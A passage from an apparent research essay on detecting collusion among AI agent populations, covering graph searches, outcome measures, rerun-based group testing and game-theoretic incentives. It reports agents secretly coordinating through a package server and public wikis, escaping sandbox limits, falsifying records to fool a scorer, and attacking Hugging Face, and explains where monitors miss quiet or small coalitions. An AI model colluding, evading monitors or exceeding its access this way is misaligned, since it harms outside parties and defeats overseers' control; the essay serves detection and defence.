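Looser restrictions help too. If each of 1,200 agents exchanges messages with at most five others, at most about 30 billion of the 1.6 × 10^24 possible groups of ten are connected. At a billion tests a second, a computer could check them all in half a minute. The extra evidence falls from 55.8 to 24.1, so a scan would need each colluder's score to rise by about 2.2 standard deviations instead of 3.3. But for groups of 20 the upper limit is 4 × 10^20, and checking that many would take more than 12,000 years.

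These counts treat a go-between as a member of the coalition. But Rose and colleagues also let members exchange information through go-betweens, and an agent might pass on a message without understanding it. The first and third agents in a chain could then collude while the second is innocent, which makes all 1,048,555 coalitions possible again. An investigator who considers only connected groups can still find all the colluders, along with some innocent go-betweens whom the investigator can clear afterwards.

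### Finding the most densely linked group

Even when a communication graph allows too many coalitions to check, a monitor can use it to decide where to look first. Agents that plan something together probably exchange messages with many of their partners, so the monitor can search for the group with the most links per member.

For example, a population might have nine agents, A to I. A, B, C and D have all exchanged messages with each other, which makes six links. E is a coordinator that has exchanged messages with A, F, G, H and I, which makes five more. A ranking by number of links would put E first, but F, G, H and I have exchanged messages only with E, and E does not belong to the densest group, which is A, B, C and D.

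A simple search removes the agent with the fewest remaining links, recalculates, and repeats. Here it removes F, G, H and I in turn, then E, and then the others.

| Agents left | Links between them | Links per agent |
|---|---|---|
| A to I | 11 | 1.22 |
| A to E, G, H, I | 10 | 1.25 |
| A to E, H, I | 9 | 1.29 |
| A to E, I | 8 | 1.33 |
| A to E | 7 | 1.40 |
| A to D | 6 | 1.50 |
| Any three of A to D | 3 | 1.00 |
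| Any two of A to D | 1 | 0.50 |

The search picks A to D after checking eight groups, although nine agents can form 502 coalitions. For 1,200 agents, it would check 1,199 groups.

The computer scientist Moses Charikar proved in 2000 that this search always finds a group at least half as dense as the densest one. Suppose the densest group has d links per agent. Each member has at least d links inside the group, since removing a member with fewer would raise the density. When the search is about to remove a member of this group for the first time, the whole group is still present, so that member has at least d links. Because the search always removes the agent with the fewest links, every other remaining agent also has at least d. Each link belongs to two agents, so the remaining agents form a group with at least d/2 links per agent.

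Andrew Goldberg showed in 1984 how to find the densest group exactly. Suppose a group's score is the number of links inside it minus a fixed penalty for each member. With a penalty of 1.4, A to D score 6 − 5.6 = 0.4. With a penalty of 1.5, they score zero and every other group scores below zero, so the highest density is 1.5 links per member.

Suppose a group scores one point for each link between its members and loses a fixed penalty for each member. A program can find the highest-scoring group by modeling the problem as a network of pipes. A pipe of width 1 runs from a source to each link, a pipe too wide to cut runs from each link to each of its two agents, and a pipe as wide as the penalty runs from each agent to a drain. To stop the flow, the program must, for each link, cut either the link's own pipe, which loses its point, or the drain pipes of both its agents, which incurs their penalties.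 The cut with the smallest total width therefore gives the highest-scoring group, which consists of the agents whose drain pipes are cut. Fast algorithms for finding this cut have existed for decades, and their running time grows only as a power of the number of agents. For 1,200 agents, trying about 30 penalties is enough to find the highest density, if each trial halves the remaining range.

Scoring agents one at a time and sorting them by score would not solve this problem, because a link counts only if both its agents are in the group. However, a fast and exact search does exist.

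The densest group may well be innocent, since in most companies it would probably be a team that the operator set up. An operator can ignore links that an assignment explains, or weight each link by the number of suspicious messages on it. Both searches still work with weights, as long as none is negative. The searches also favour large groups. Ten agents that all talk to each other have 4.5 links per agent, so they would not stand out in a population where everyone talks to a dozen others, which has 6 links per agent. Small hidden groups can escape all known fast methods.

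### A message board with 1,200 members

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had meant each of the tens of thousands of agents in its cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, to work alone, so the intended graph had no links and no possible coalitions. But the agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and some used it to leave notes for each other. The 1,200 or so agents on the main message board posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, according to METR, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

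Any agent on the board could read what any other had written, so the graph was almost fully linked, and requiring colluders to be connected ruled out almost none of the 10^361 possible coalitions. However, the board put most of the evidence in one place. To find the participants, OpenAI searched transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions for the board's location followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that its data covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

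A text search identified nearly all the members of a very large coalition without testing any coalitions. It worked because the investigators already knew where the board was and what its messages looked like.

Being on the board also predicted which agents would join the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. If OpenAI had stopped every agent on the board, it would have stopped all 700 attackers and about 500 others, but those others had also been communicating when they were meant to be isolated.

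The list of members does not show who worked closely with whom. An investigator could build a more useful graph from the 24,778 messages that METR classed as aimed at particular recipients. Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed teams, which might appear in the graph as dense groups. One agent acted as a coordinator, much like E in the example. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that METR could trace to it.

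Links based on the names in messages can be wrong, because any agent could post under any name. One agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began publishing cryptographic keys that let others check who had written a message, but they had signed only 429 messages by the end of 13 July. METR avoided most of this problem because it had the transcripts and could trace almost any message to its author.

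### The signals before the attack

The agents had used at least one message board before the one that OpenAI's staff found in July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first note to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether others had a file it needed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's security systems then produced three clearer signals.

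| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board. | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it on 6 July and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. |
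| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity connected with the server. | OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day. |

The new server started with an empty cache, so the old messages were gone, but agents were writing to each other again by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to act.

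These signals came from a network scan, a crash and odd account activity, all side effects of what the agents were doing, and none came from testing groups of agents. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but its seriousness was misjudged. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the board existed, or why communication between the agents mattered.

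An operator with limited time could also have used the tasks to decide which agents to check first, starting with those that had spent longest on tasks no model had solved. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to take part.

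### What the review cost

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used about $400,000 of free credits to have AI agents analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens. At that price, about $300 per transcript, reviewing 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million, which is expensive but far less than exhaustive screening would cost.

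Understanding the transcripts took much longer than processing them. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed the team to process 400 million tokens a minute, so even if the transcripts averaged ten million tokens each, a single pass through them all would have taken little more than half an hour. But the messages were hard to interpret out of context, and the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of their own, which three people could not check thoroughly. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and METR took some time to notice.

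METR's evidence had other gaps:

- The first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Only for the third did OpenAI provide the much larger set of agents that had used the board.
- Most transcripts were missing some activity, so METR had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.
- OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, which METR believes carried a small minority of the relevant communication.
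- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. Those METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
- The analysis agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that they lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

Staff attention was the limiting factor in this case. Before the attack, staff had the relevant signals and misjudged them. Afterwards, a simple search found the participants, and most of the effort went into working out what they had done and why. How much work this takes depends on how much the agents write and how hard their writing is to interpret, and neither would have changed if there had been a thousand times fewer possible coalitions.

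But this collusion was easy to detect. The colluders were numerous and wrote in the open, and their traffic was heavy enough to crash a server. They were also breaking a simple rule, so a single message between two agents proved that something was wrong. In the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to tamper with their records were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators. A coalition of ten that used permitted channels and wrote little would have been much harder to find. People are also more likely to hear about noisy incidents, so the known cases probably make detection look easier than it is.

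### A second message board on a public wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported another large case in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on timed tests that required looking up information on the web. They were supposed to be able only to read web pages, but they found a way to write on the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted under 3,700 different names over six weeks. They chose the names themselves, so the number of agents may be different.

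Von Arx and colleagues think this was probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The first successful post was on 24 May, and activity jumped on 16 June, when agents began to address each other directly. Internet addresses connected with OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI had found the wiki and probably intervened. If they are right, some OpenAI staff knew of the agents' collusion through a shared page only days before the on-call team let the ExploitGym run continue.

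Here, too, a shared channel made nearly every coalition possible and left most of the evidence in one place. The wiki keeps a public history of most edits, so four outsiders could reconstruct much of what happened without access to OpenAI's systems. But they could read only what the agents had posted, not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI could in principle read everything its agents wrote, but it first had to realise that a neglected wiki was worth monitoring.

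Other people soon found more sites. On the day of the report, Willison (2026) mentioned hints in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents had used many other wikis. Volunteers were still finding new sites the following week, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A Fortune headline (2026) reported 12 more websites. Agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and had exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites.

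### Channels that are missing from the graph

These discoveries suggest a serious objection to using communication graphs at all. A graph contains only the channels the operator knows about, and colluders have good reason to use others. If the operator considers only coalitions that are connected in the graph, one unknown channel can leave the real coalition off the list of candidates.

The damage depends on the kind of channel. Suppose 1,200 agents work in sealed teams of four, and one agent finds a secret way to write to one agent in another team. This adds only the 2^6 = 64 coalitions that contain both of these agents and any selection of their six teammates, so the total rises from 3,300 to 3,364. But if the agents find a place where they can all read and write, the total becomes 1.7 × 10^361. Missing an occasional private link is therefore much less serious for an operator than missing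 a shared place.

Shared places are also easier to search for than private links. A monitor can count how many agents contacted each address, without comparing agents with each other. If 10,000 agents each contact 100 addresses, the monitor has a million records, which a computer can sort in seconds. The same agents could form about 50 million pairs and more than 10^3010 coalitions. Many shared addresses would be innocent, such as the manual of a popular programming language. It would be harder to explain why many agents contacted a 25-year-old wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

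Counting works less well for quiet channels. Thirty edits in about two months, as on the chemistry wiki, might not stand out among millions of visits. Some channels don't appear in network traffic records at all, for example when agents pass information through files they can all edit.

An operator can also use the graph without relying on it completely. In the weighted average of likelihood ratios, the operator could give 99% of the weight to coalitions that the graph allows and spread the remaining 1% over all coalitions. Detecting an allowed coalition then requires only 0.01 units more log evidence than if the allowed coalitions had all the weight. Detecting any other coalition requires 4.6 units more than it would without the graph. With the weights that favour small coalitions, a pair with no known link would require 18.8 units instead of 14.2, in addition to the usual allowance for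 the false-alarm rate. With enough evidence, the operator could still detect two agents that communicate by an unknown route.

Operators can also answer the objection by monitoring agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, instead of the channel. Many agents wrote about the message board in their chain of thought, and one wrote "We've found other agents!" on discovering it. A monitor that reads this text can detect that an agent is in contact with others even if the operator does not know the channel exists. This works only as long as agents write down what they are doing.

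### What developers monitor now

OpenAI's plans after the incident rely heavily on reading agents' reasoning. The company has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of problems including deception, cheating and attempts to get around security. OpenAI is also developing rules under which unauthorised coordination between agents or runs may trigger an escalation. It is closing off routes out of its test environments so that fewer unknown channels are available.

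Under the plan, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the on-call teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody responds. Under such a rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have stopped the run if the monitor had rated it as severe.

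The rule also means that false alarms can halt legitimate work. If a monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one honest agent in a thousand, an evaluation with 30,000 honest agents will produce 30 false alerts. At half an hour each, staff would need 15 hours to review them, and legitimate work would stop for each alert they could not resolve in time.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so this is weak evidence that the methods would detect a different kind of collusion.

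Anthropic has tried a different arrangement, in which agents may communicate freely but only through channels the company controls. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent ran in its own isolated environment without internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway that passed requests to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed all the team's actions offline.

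The 1,000 agents could form about 10^301 coalitions, since any of them could leave notes in the database for any other. But all authorised traffic went through one gateway, much as messages go through the central agent in the earlier example. The agents wrote about 2 billion tokens, which a monitor could read once for about $2,000 if it cost $1 per million tokens. The gateway reduces the number of places where an unknown channel could exist, but it can't rule one out, because OpenAI's agents also built their message board on a service the company had provided.

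Dividing the team into sealed groups of four would have made monitoring simpler but might have ruined the project. In Anthropic's earlier work on the same proof, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. When agents have to work together on this scale, a message between two of them is no longer a warning sign, and a monitor must judge what they are working on. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties that hold for each agent often fail to hold for the group, so checking agents one at a time can miss harmful work that they have split among themselves.

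## Measuring outcomes and removing agents to locate a coalition

An operator that can't tell how agents have split up harmful work can still measure its outcome. Suppose 1,200 agents schedule patients for a group of hospitals, and the average wait is normally four hours. If it rises to six, something has gone wrong. The operator would see this increase whichever of the 10^361 possible coalitions caused it, but the average wait doesn't show which one did, or whether any did.

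With only one test, the monitor doesn't need the extra evidence, up to 832 units, that a search through every coalition can require. The difficulty is that the total varies by chance. If each agent's job is worth 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the jobs are independent, the total for 1,200 agents has a standard deviation of about 69. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the total falls about 208 points below its average. Whether a coalition sets off the alarm therefore depends on the damage it does rather than its size. Two colluders that ruin only their own jobs lower the total by 20 points, which the monitor will miss, but two that delete a database everyone needs will probably set off the alarm.

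Economists have long looked for collusion in outcomes, because cartels keep their messages secret. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) sets out conditions that bids in a procurement auction meet if the firms are competing. One is that the bids are independent after allowing for public information about costs. Another is that a firm's bid depends on its rivals' costs and not on who the rivals are. Cartel members often submit deliberately high bids to make a fixed auction look competitive, and these bids can break both conditions.

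An independence test compares firms two at a time, so it doesn't require a list of possible cartels, but it can miss real cartels. During the known lifetime of one cartel, such a test found nothing unusual in 89% of the pairs of firms. With AI agents, it could also raise false alarms, since honest copies of one model tend to make similar choices.

### Collusion as a shortfall

Nakamura and colleagues measure collusion among AI agents by comparing the team's result with what it should have been. In their framework, Colosseum, the team's goal is a sum of smaller rewards,

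F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x),

where x lists all the agents' decisions and each reward usually depends on only a few of them. A coalition S is Δ-collusive if its decisions lower the total by at least Δ:

F(x*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ.

Here x_S stands for the coalition's decisions and x_rest for everyone else's, which stay at their normal values. In theory, x* is the best possible set of decisions. Real teams rarely find it, so in practice x* is what the team does when nobody colludes. The shortfall is called regret.

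In one of the three tasks, agents act for software engineers, and each claims at most one job from a shared list. The team earns points for every job it covers, and more for urgent ones. It loses points when an agent takes a job it lacks the skills or time for, and when two agents claim the same job.

A second measure, coalition advantage, shows who bears the losses. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it. If two colluders have regrets of 0 and 1, and their four teammates have regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 6, the advantage is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.

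### Results from nineteen models

Nakamura and colleagues tested private channels between two agents. They picked the pair at random and ran each of 19 models on the same problems with and without the channel. In a separate condition, they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

With that instruction, the pair's advantage rose in 15 models instead of 11, and the collusion score of its messages rose by at least a point in 15 instead of 2. On average across the models, the private channel alone raised the collusion score by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect may be zero. The channel therefore changed the agents' messages, but the experiment doesn't show that it generally changed their actions.

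One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did gain an advantage when Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of problems from 10 to 50, with an average rise of 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its advantage had already risen a lot, which makes a positive result more likely. The channel also let the pair communicate more, so secrecy may not have caused the gain.

Copies of Kimi K2 were among the agents that planned to collude but gained little from it. Nakamura and colleagues checked whether teammates had already taken the best jobs by letting the colluders choose first. The colluders still gained little, so they had not taken the better options available to them. Measuring outcomes does not help detect such plans, although the plans would be a useful warning about what a more capable model might do.

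Teams came closer to the best result when every agent could write to every other, and a private channel then had less effect on their behaviour. In a meeting-scheduling task, some agents spread the false claim that a colleague was away all week. The more agents repeated the claim, the more their teammates believed it, but the repetition affected the team's total score less. Lies about several different colleagues lowered the score more, even though fewer agents believed them. In networks where a message could reach anyone in at most two steps, agents could check claims with each other and often rejected the false ones.

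An outcome measure can also show whether a safeguard works. Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel of agents that had been told to collude, and post any coalition planning on the public board. Across 40 problems, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

### What a measure of results misses

A coalition can benefit itself without worsening the overall result. In Colosseum's hospital task, departments schedule patients and one agent distributes supplies. Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to favour themselves while leaving the overall result unchanged. When the coalition included the supply agent, it usually came out ahead. Overall regret stayed at the level of honest teams, between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an alarm on the overall result would not have gone off. Coalitions with the supply agent that tried to damage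 the overall result, even at their own expense, raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.30, which is much easier to notice.

Coalition advantage can reveal this kind of favouritism if the operator knows the coalition's members. An operator who doesn't know them could sort the agents by regret to find the group of each size with the highest advantage, but would again have to allow for the number of candidate groups.

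Regret also requires a goal that someone can write down and score. That is possible for a list of software jobs but much harder for a research project. Even a precise score may not measure the harm. In the July 2026 incident, agents trying to do better on a cybersecurity test damaged an outside company. An operator watching only for a drop in test scores would have had no reason to suspect this.

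A shortfall in the total doesn't prove collusion, because a hard problem, a weak model or a broken tool can also cause one. Colosseum allows for this by comparing runs of the same problem with and without the suspected cause, but outside an experiment, an operator may have no honest run to compare with. Measuring the total can also miss collusion. Kimi K2 agents playing hospital departments were told to sabotage the total, but overall regret was only 0.07, about the same as for an honest team.

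### Finding the members by running the task again

After a bad result, the operator can look for the cause by repeating the task without some of the agents. Suppose there is one coalition, and collusion appears in every run that includes all its members and in no other run. A rerun can then detect the colluders within a larger group, whereas a test that responded only to the exact set of colluders required screening every possible coalition.

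The simplest method is to leave out one agent at a time. The coalition's members are the agents whose removal stops the collusion. For 1,200 agents this takes 1,200 runs, whatever the size of the coalition.

*Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) describes a faster search for small groups, which leaves out half the candidates at once. If collusion stops, at least one member is in that half. If collusion continues, the search leaves that half out for good and looks in the other. The table shows the search for two colluders, C and F, among eight agents, A to H.

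| Run | Agents present | Collusion? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, F, G, H | No | At least one member is among A, B, C and D |
| 2 | C, D, E, F, G, H | Yes | Discard A and B |
| 3 | D, E, F, G, H | No | C is a member |
| 4 | C, G, H | No | Another member is among D, E and F |
| 5 | C, F, G, H | Yes | Discard D and E, so F is a member |

A sixth run with only C and F would confirm that they are the whole coalition. The search needs at most about log₂ n runs to find each member, or k log₂ n runs to find k members. For 1,200 agents, that is at most 11 runs per member, so finding a pair takes at most 22 runs, while testing every pair separately would take 719,400. Finding ten colluders takes at most 110 runs, although there are more than 10^24 possible groups of ten.

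No method that gets one yes-or-no answer per run can do much better. T runs can produce only 2^T possible sequences of answers, so distinguishing all 719,400 pairs takes at least 20 runs. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) give a stricter limit in *Group Testing*. If all N candidates are equally likely, no method can find the right one in T runs with a probability above 2^T/N. For ten colluders among 1,200 agents, even the best method has less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding in 70 runs.

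If the coalition could be any size, then by the same argument, locating it requires 1,200 runs in the worst case, so leaving out one agent at a time is as good as any other method. The number of runs, like the evidence needed for a scan, depends on the logarithm of the number of possible coalitions.

### Pooled tests

Searches of this kind come from medicine. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed a cheaper way to screen men called up for the US armed forces for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from several men and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each man separately. If p is the share of men infected and each pool contains s men, the expected number of tests per man is

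1/s + 1 − (1 − p)^s.

When 1% of the men are infected, pools of 11 reduce the number of tests by about 80%.

In a search for colluders, the agents left out of a run correspond to a pool of blood samples. If collusion stops, at least one of those agents is a member of the coalition, just as a positive test means that at least one sample in the pool is infected. Methods for testing pooled blood therefore work unchanged for finding a single coalition. For example, Aldridge and colleagues describe a version of the halving search that first divides n agents into k groups, where k is the number of coalition members, so that each group contains one member on average. It takes about k log₂(n/k) runs plus a number proportional to k.

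Dorfman's method uses more runs than halving but can take less time. With 12 colluders among 1,200 agents, it needs about 235 runs on average, while halving needs at most 132. But each halving step depends on the previous result, so the steps must be done in sequence. If a run takes a day, halving could take more than four months, while Dorfman's method finishes in two days if the operator can do all of each round's runs at once.

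Pooling helps only when colluders are rare. When 30% of the men are infected, Dorfman's method saves 1% of the tests. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that if about 37% or more of the population is affected, no method that is always right can guarantee using fewer tests than testing everyone separately.

### Several coalitions at once

Leaving out one agent at a time can fail completely if there are two coalitions. Suppose A colludes with B, and C colludes with D. Whichever agent the operator leaves out, the other pair still colludes, so every agent looks innocent.

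The halving search still works because it discards agents whenever collusion continues without them. It ends with one complete coalition, such as C and D. The operator can then exclude C and D from all further runs and search again. Finding twenty separate pairs among 1,200 agents would take at most 440 runs, plus one more to check that no coalition is left. If coalitions don't overlap, these searches can run partly in parallel. *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs* (Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang, 2022) gives a method that, for n agents, needs a number of rounds of parallel runs that grows only as (log n)³, although the total number of runs can grow as n(log n)⁵.

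Listing every coalition is harder when coalitions share members. If A colludes with B, and B colludes with C, removing A and B hides the second pair. Angluin and Chen treat this as learning a hidden hypergraph, a collection of groups drawn from a set of points. Their example is a set of chemicals, some of which react only in certain combinations. A test tube shows a reaction if it contains every ingredient of at least one such combination.

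Hidden pairs can be found with few tests. *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge* (Angluin and Chen, 2004) gives a method whose number of tests per pair grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. For larger groups of equal size k, Angluin and Chen's 2006 method still needs a number of tests proportional to the number of groups, but the guarantee includes a factor of 2^(4k), which is 256 for pairs and about 10^12 for groups of ten.

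Finding coalitions can take many more runs when they differ in size. Suppose 50 agents form five teams of ten, and any two members of the same team collude whenever both are present. Five agents, one from each team, also form a coalition. To detect it, the operator must avoid runs in which a pair is already colluding, so each run can include only one agent from each team. There are 10^5 ways to choose them, and each run tests only one, so the operator may need 100,000 runs. Angluin and Chen use a similar construction to prove that the number of runs can grow as (2m/r)^(r/2), where m is the number of coalitions and r is the size of the largest.

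But an operator who only wants to stop the collusion doesn't need the complete list. All 50 agents in this example belong to colluding pairs, which the halving search finds easily. More generally, the operator can keep finding a coalition and excluding its members until collusion stops. Every excluded agent belonged to a coalition, and finding each one takes about a dozen runs at most when the population is 1,200. Some colluders may remain, but none of them has a complete coalition left.

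### When reruns give the wrong answer

These searches assume that the same agents always behave the same way. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a coalition may collude in one run and not in the next. If it colludes in only half the runs that include all its members, the chance of seeing no collusion in 11 such runs is about 1 in 2,000. Repeating each step of the search for a pair up to 11 times therefore keeps the overall chance of an error near 1%, but raises the maximum from 22 runs to 242.

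If the measure of the result is noisy, the search needs more runs. Suppose the collusion lowers the joint score by one standard deviation of its normal variation. The operator could then average 36 runs at each step, or 792 in total, for about a 3% chance of an error somewhere in the search. The operator also needs to know what a smaller team would normally score, since leaving out half the agents lowers the joint score even if they are honest.

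*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for random behaviour when looking for the step that caused a failure. It has the same agent repeat the choice at one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. But a failure may not have a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that failures often have several plausible explanations.

Interchangeable members cause a different error. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the July message board handed its work to a new agent when its computing budget was running low. If another agent would have taken over anyway, a rerun without the first agent would still show collusion, and the first agent would wrongly appear uninvolved. This error is especially likely in a population of copies.

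Some runs can't be repeated. For example, an operator can't let agents attack a real company again to find out which of them were necessary. A simulated company would be safer, but the agents might notice that it's simulated and behave differently. A search can also take too long. The main July message board was active for about five days, so 22 similar runs in sequence would take about 110 days.

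Colosseum uses tasks in which a formula gives the score for any set of decisions, so an analyst can replace the coalition's decisions with normal ones and recalculate the score without rerunning the agents. This shows the direct effect of the coalition's decisions, but not how the other agents would have reacted to the normal ones.

### Whether any coalition could gain

Before deployment, an operator can ask whether any group of agents would benefit from abandoning the plan and working only for itself. Deng and Papadimitriou study this question for games on a graph in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (1994). Each link between two players has a value, and the value v(S) of a coalition S is the sum of the values of the links between its members. In their example, cities must divide the income from the highways that connect them.

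For AI agents, a link could represent what two agents can achieve by working together. Suppose the operator's plan gives agent i a reward x_i, and the rewards add up to the value of all the links. A coalition S gains by leaving if its value, v(S), is greater than its members' total reward, x(S). If no coalition can gain by leaving, game theorists say the rewards are in the core.

In an example with three agents, the link between A and B is worth 7, and C's links to A and B are worth 1 each. The total is 9, and the operator gives each agent 3. A and B together receive 6 but could get 7 on their own, so they gain by leaving.

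If no link has a negative value, a computer can answer the question for a large population without checking each coalition. It uses the same network of pipes as the search for the densest group, except that each link's pipe from the source is as wide as the link's value and each agent's pipe to the drain is as wide as the agent's reward. For any coalition S, cutting its members' drain pipes and the source pipes of all links not entirely inside S stops the flow. The total width of this cut is

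x(S) + v(all) − v(S),

which is less than v(all) exactly when S gains. For A and B it is 6 + 9 − 7 = 8, which is less than 9. A program therefore needs to find only the narrowest cut, and fast algorithms for that are standard.

The operator can also choose rewards that remove the incentive. If every agent receives half the value of each of its links, A and B get 4 each and C gets 1. Any coalition then receives the full value of the links between its members, plus half the value of its links to outsiders. A coalition that left would lose the value from its links to outsiders and keep the rest, so it can't gain by leaving as long as no link has a negative value. This division is the Shapley value, which gives each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

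Agents that get in each other's way, for example by competing for the same computer, have a link with a negative value. A pipe can't have a negative width, so the method fails. Deng and Papadimitriou prove that when positive and negative links are mixed, deciding whether some coalition gains is NP-complete. Checking whether a given coalition gains is easy, but nobody knows a method that always finds such a coalition quickly.

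The difficulty remains even if agents share the value of each link equally. Suppose the links are worth 4 between A and B, −3 between A and C, and 1 between B and C. Equal sharing gives A and B a total of 3, but they could get 4 without C. A coalition gains by splitting off whenever its links to outsiders add up to less than zero. Finding such a coalition is as hard as max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph into two parts so that the links between them have the greatest total weight.

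The number of coalitions is the same whether or not some links are negative, so the number alone does not make the question hard. For 20 or 30 agents, a computer can check every coalition. Estimating the links may be harder, because the operator would have to know what any two agents could gain together, including by methods nobody has thought of. Agents may also collude without gaining anything themselves, as some did in July 2026.

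## Populations made of copies of one model

The count of 2^n − n − 1 possible coalitions treats every agent as distinct. In a population of copies, many of the differences may not matter. If agents 17 and 512 run the same model with the same prompt on the same kind of task, replacing one with the other should not change a coalition's behavior much.

### Counting coalitions by type

Suppose agents of the same type are interchangeable. To describe a coalition, it is then enough to state how many agents of each type take part. A type with n_i agents can supply any number from 0 to n_i, which gives n_i + 1 options, so the number of cases for m types is

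(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) … (n_m + 1).

If copies of the same model are interchangeable, 1,200 agents split evenly between two models can form 601 × 601 = 361,201 different groups, three of which have fewer than two members and so are not coalitions. A computer could list them all in an instant. If each agent counts as different, the same agents can form about 10^361 coalitions.

But two copies with different prompts, roles or memories may not be interchangeable, and each such difference multiplies the number of types.

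| How the 1,200 agents differ | Types | Agents of each type | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1,200 | 1,201 |
| Two models | 2 | 600 | 361,201 |
| Two models, three roles | 6 | 200 | about 6.6 × 10^13 |
| The same, and half have read a certain shared page | 12 | 100 | about 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 300 different prompts | 300 | 4 | about 5 × 10^209 |
| Every agent is different | 1,200 | 1 | about 1.7 × 10^361 |

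With 12 types there are already too many cases to test them all, but small coalitions remain manageable. There are about 2 × 10^13 possible groups of two to five agents, but only 6,175 different combinations of types among them.

Counting by type shortens the list of situations an operator has to test before deployment, but not the search for a coalition's members afterwards. If ten of 1,200 identical copies collude, that is one case in the first row of the table, but the operator still needs to know which of about 10^24 possible groups of ten to stop.

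### Copies that coordinate without messages

Counting by type is useful only if the number of copies and the mix of models largely determine what a group does. The simplest evidence comes from copies that have no contact with each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* compared 16 models with 301 people on 12 open questions, such as naming any city. When nothing depended on the answers, two copies of a model agreed 58% of the time, while two people agreed 14% of the time. A promised reward for matching raised these figures to 72% and 31%. With a reward for giving different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, and people 4%.

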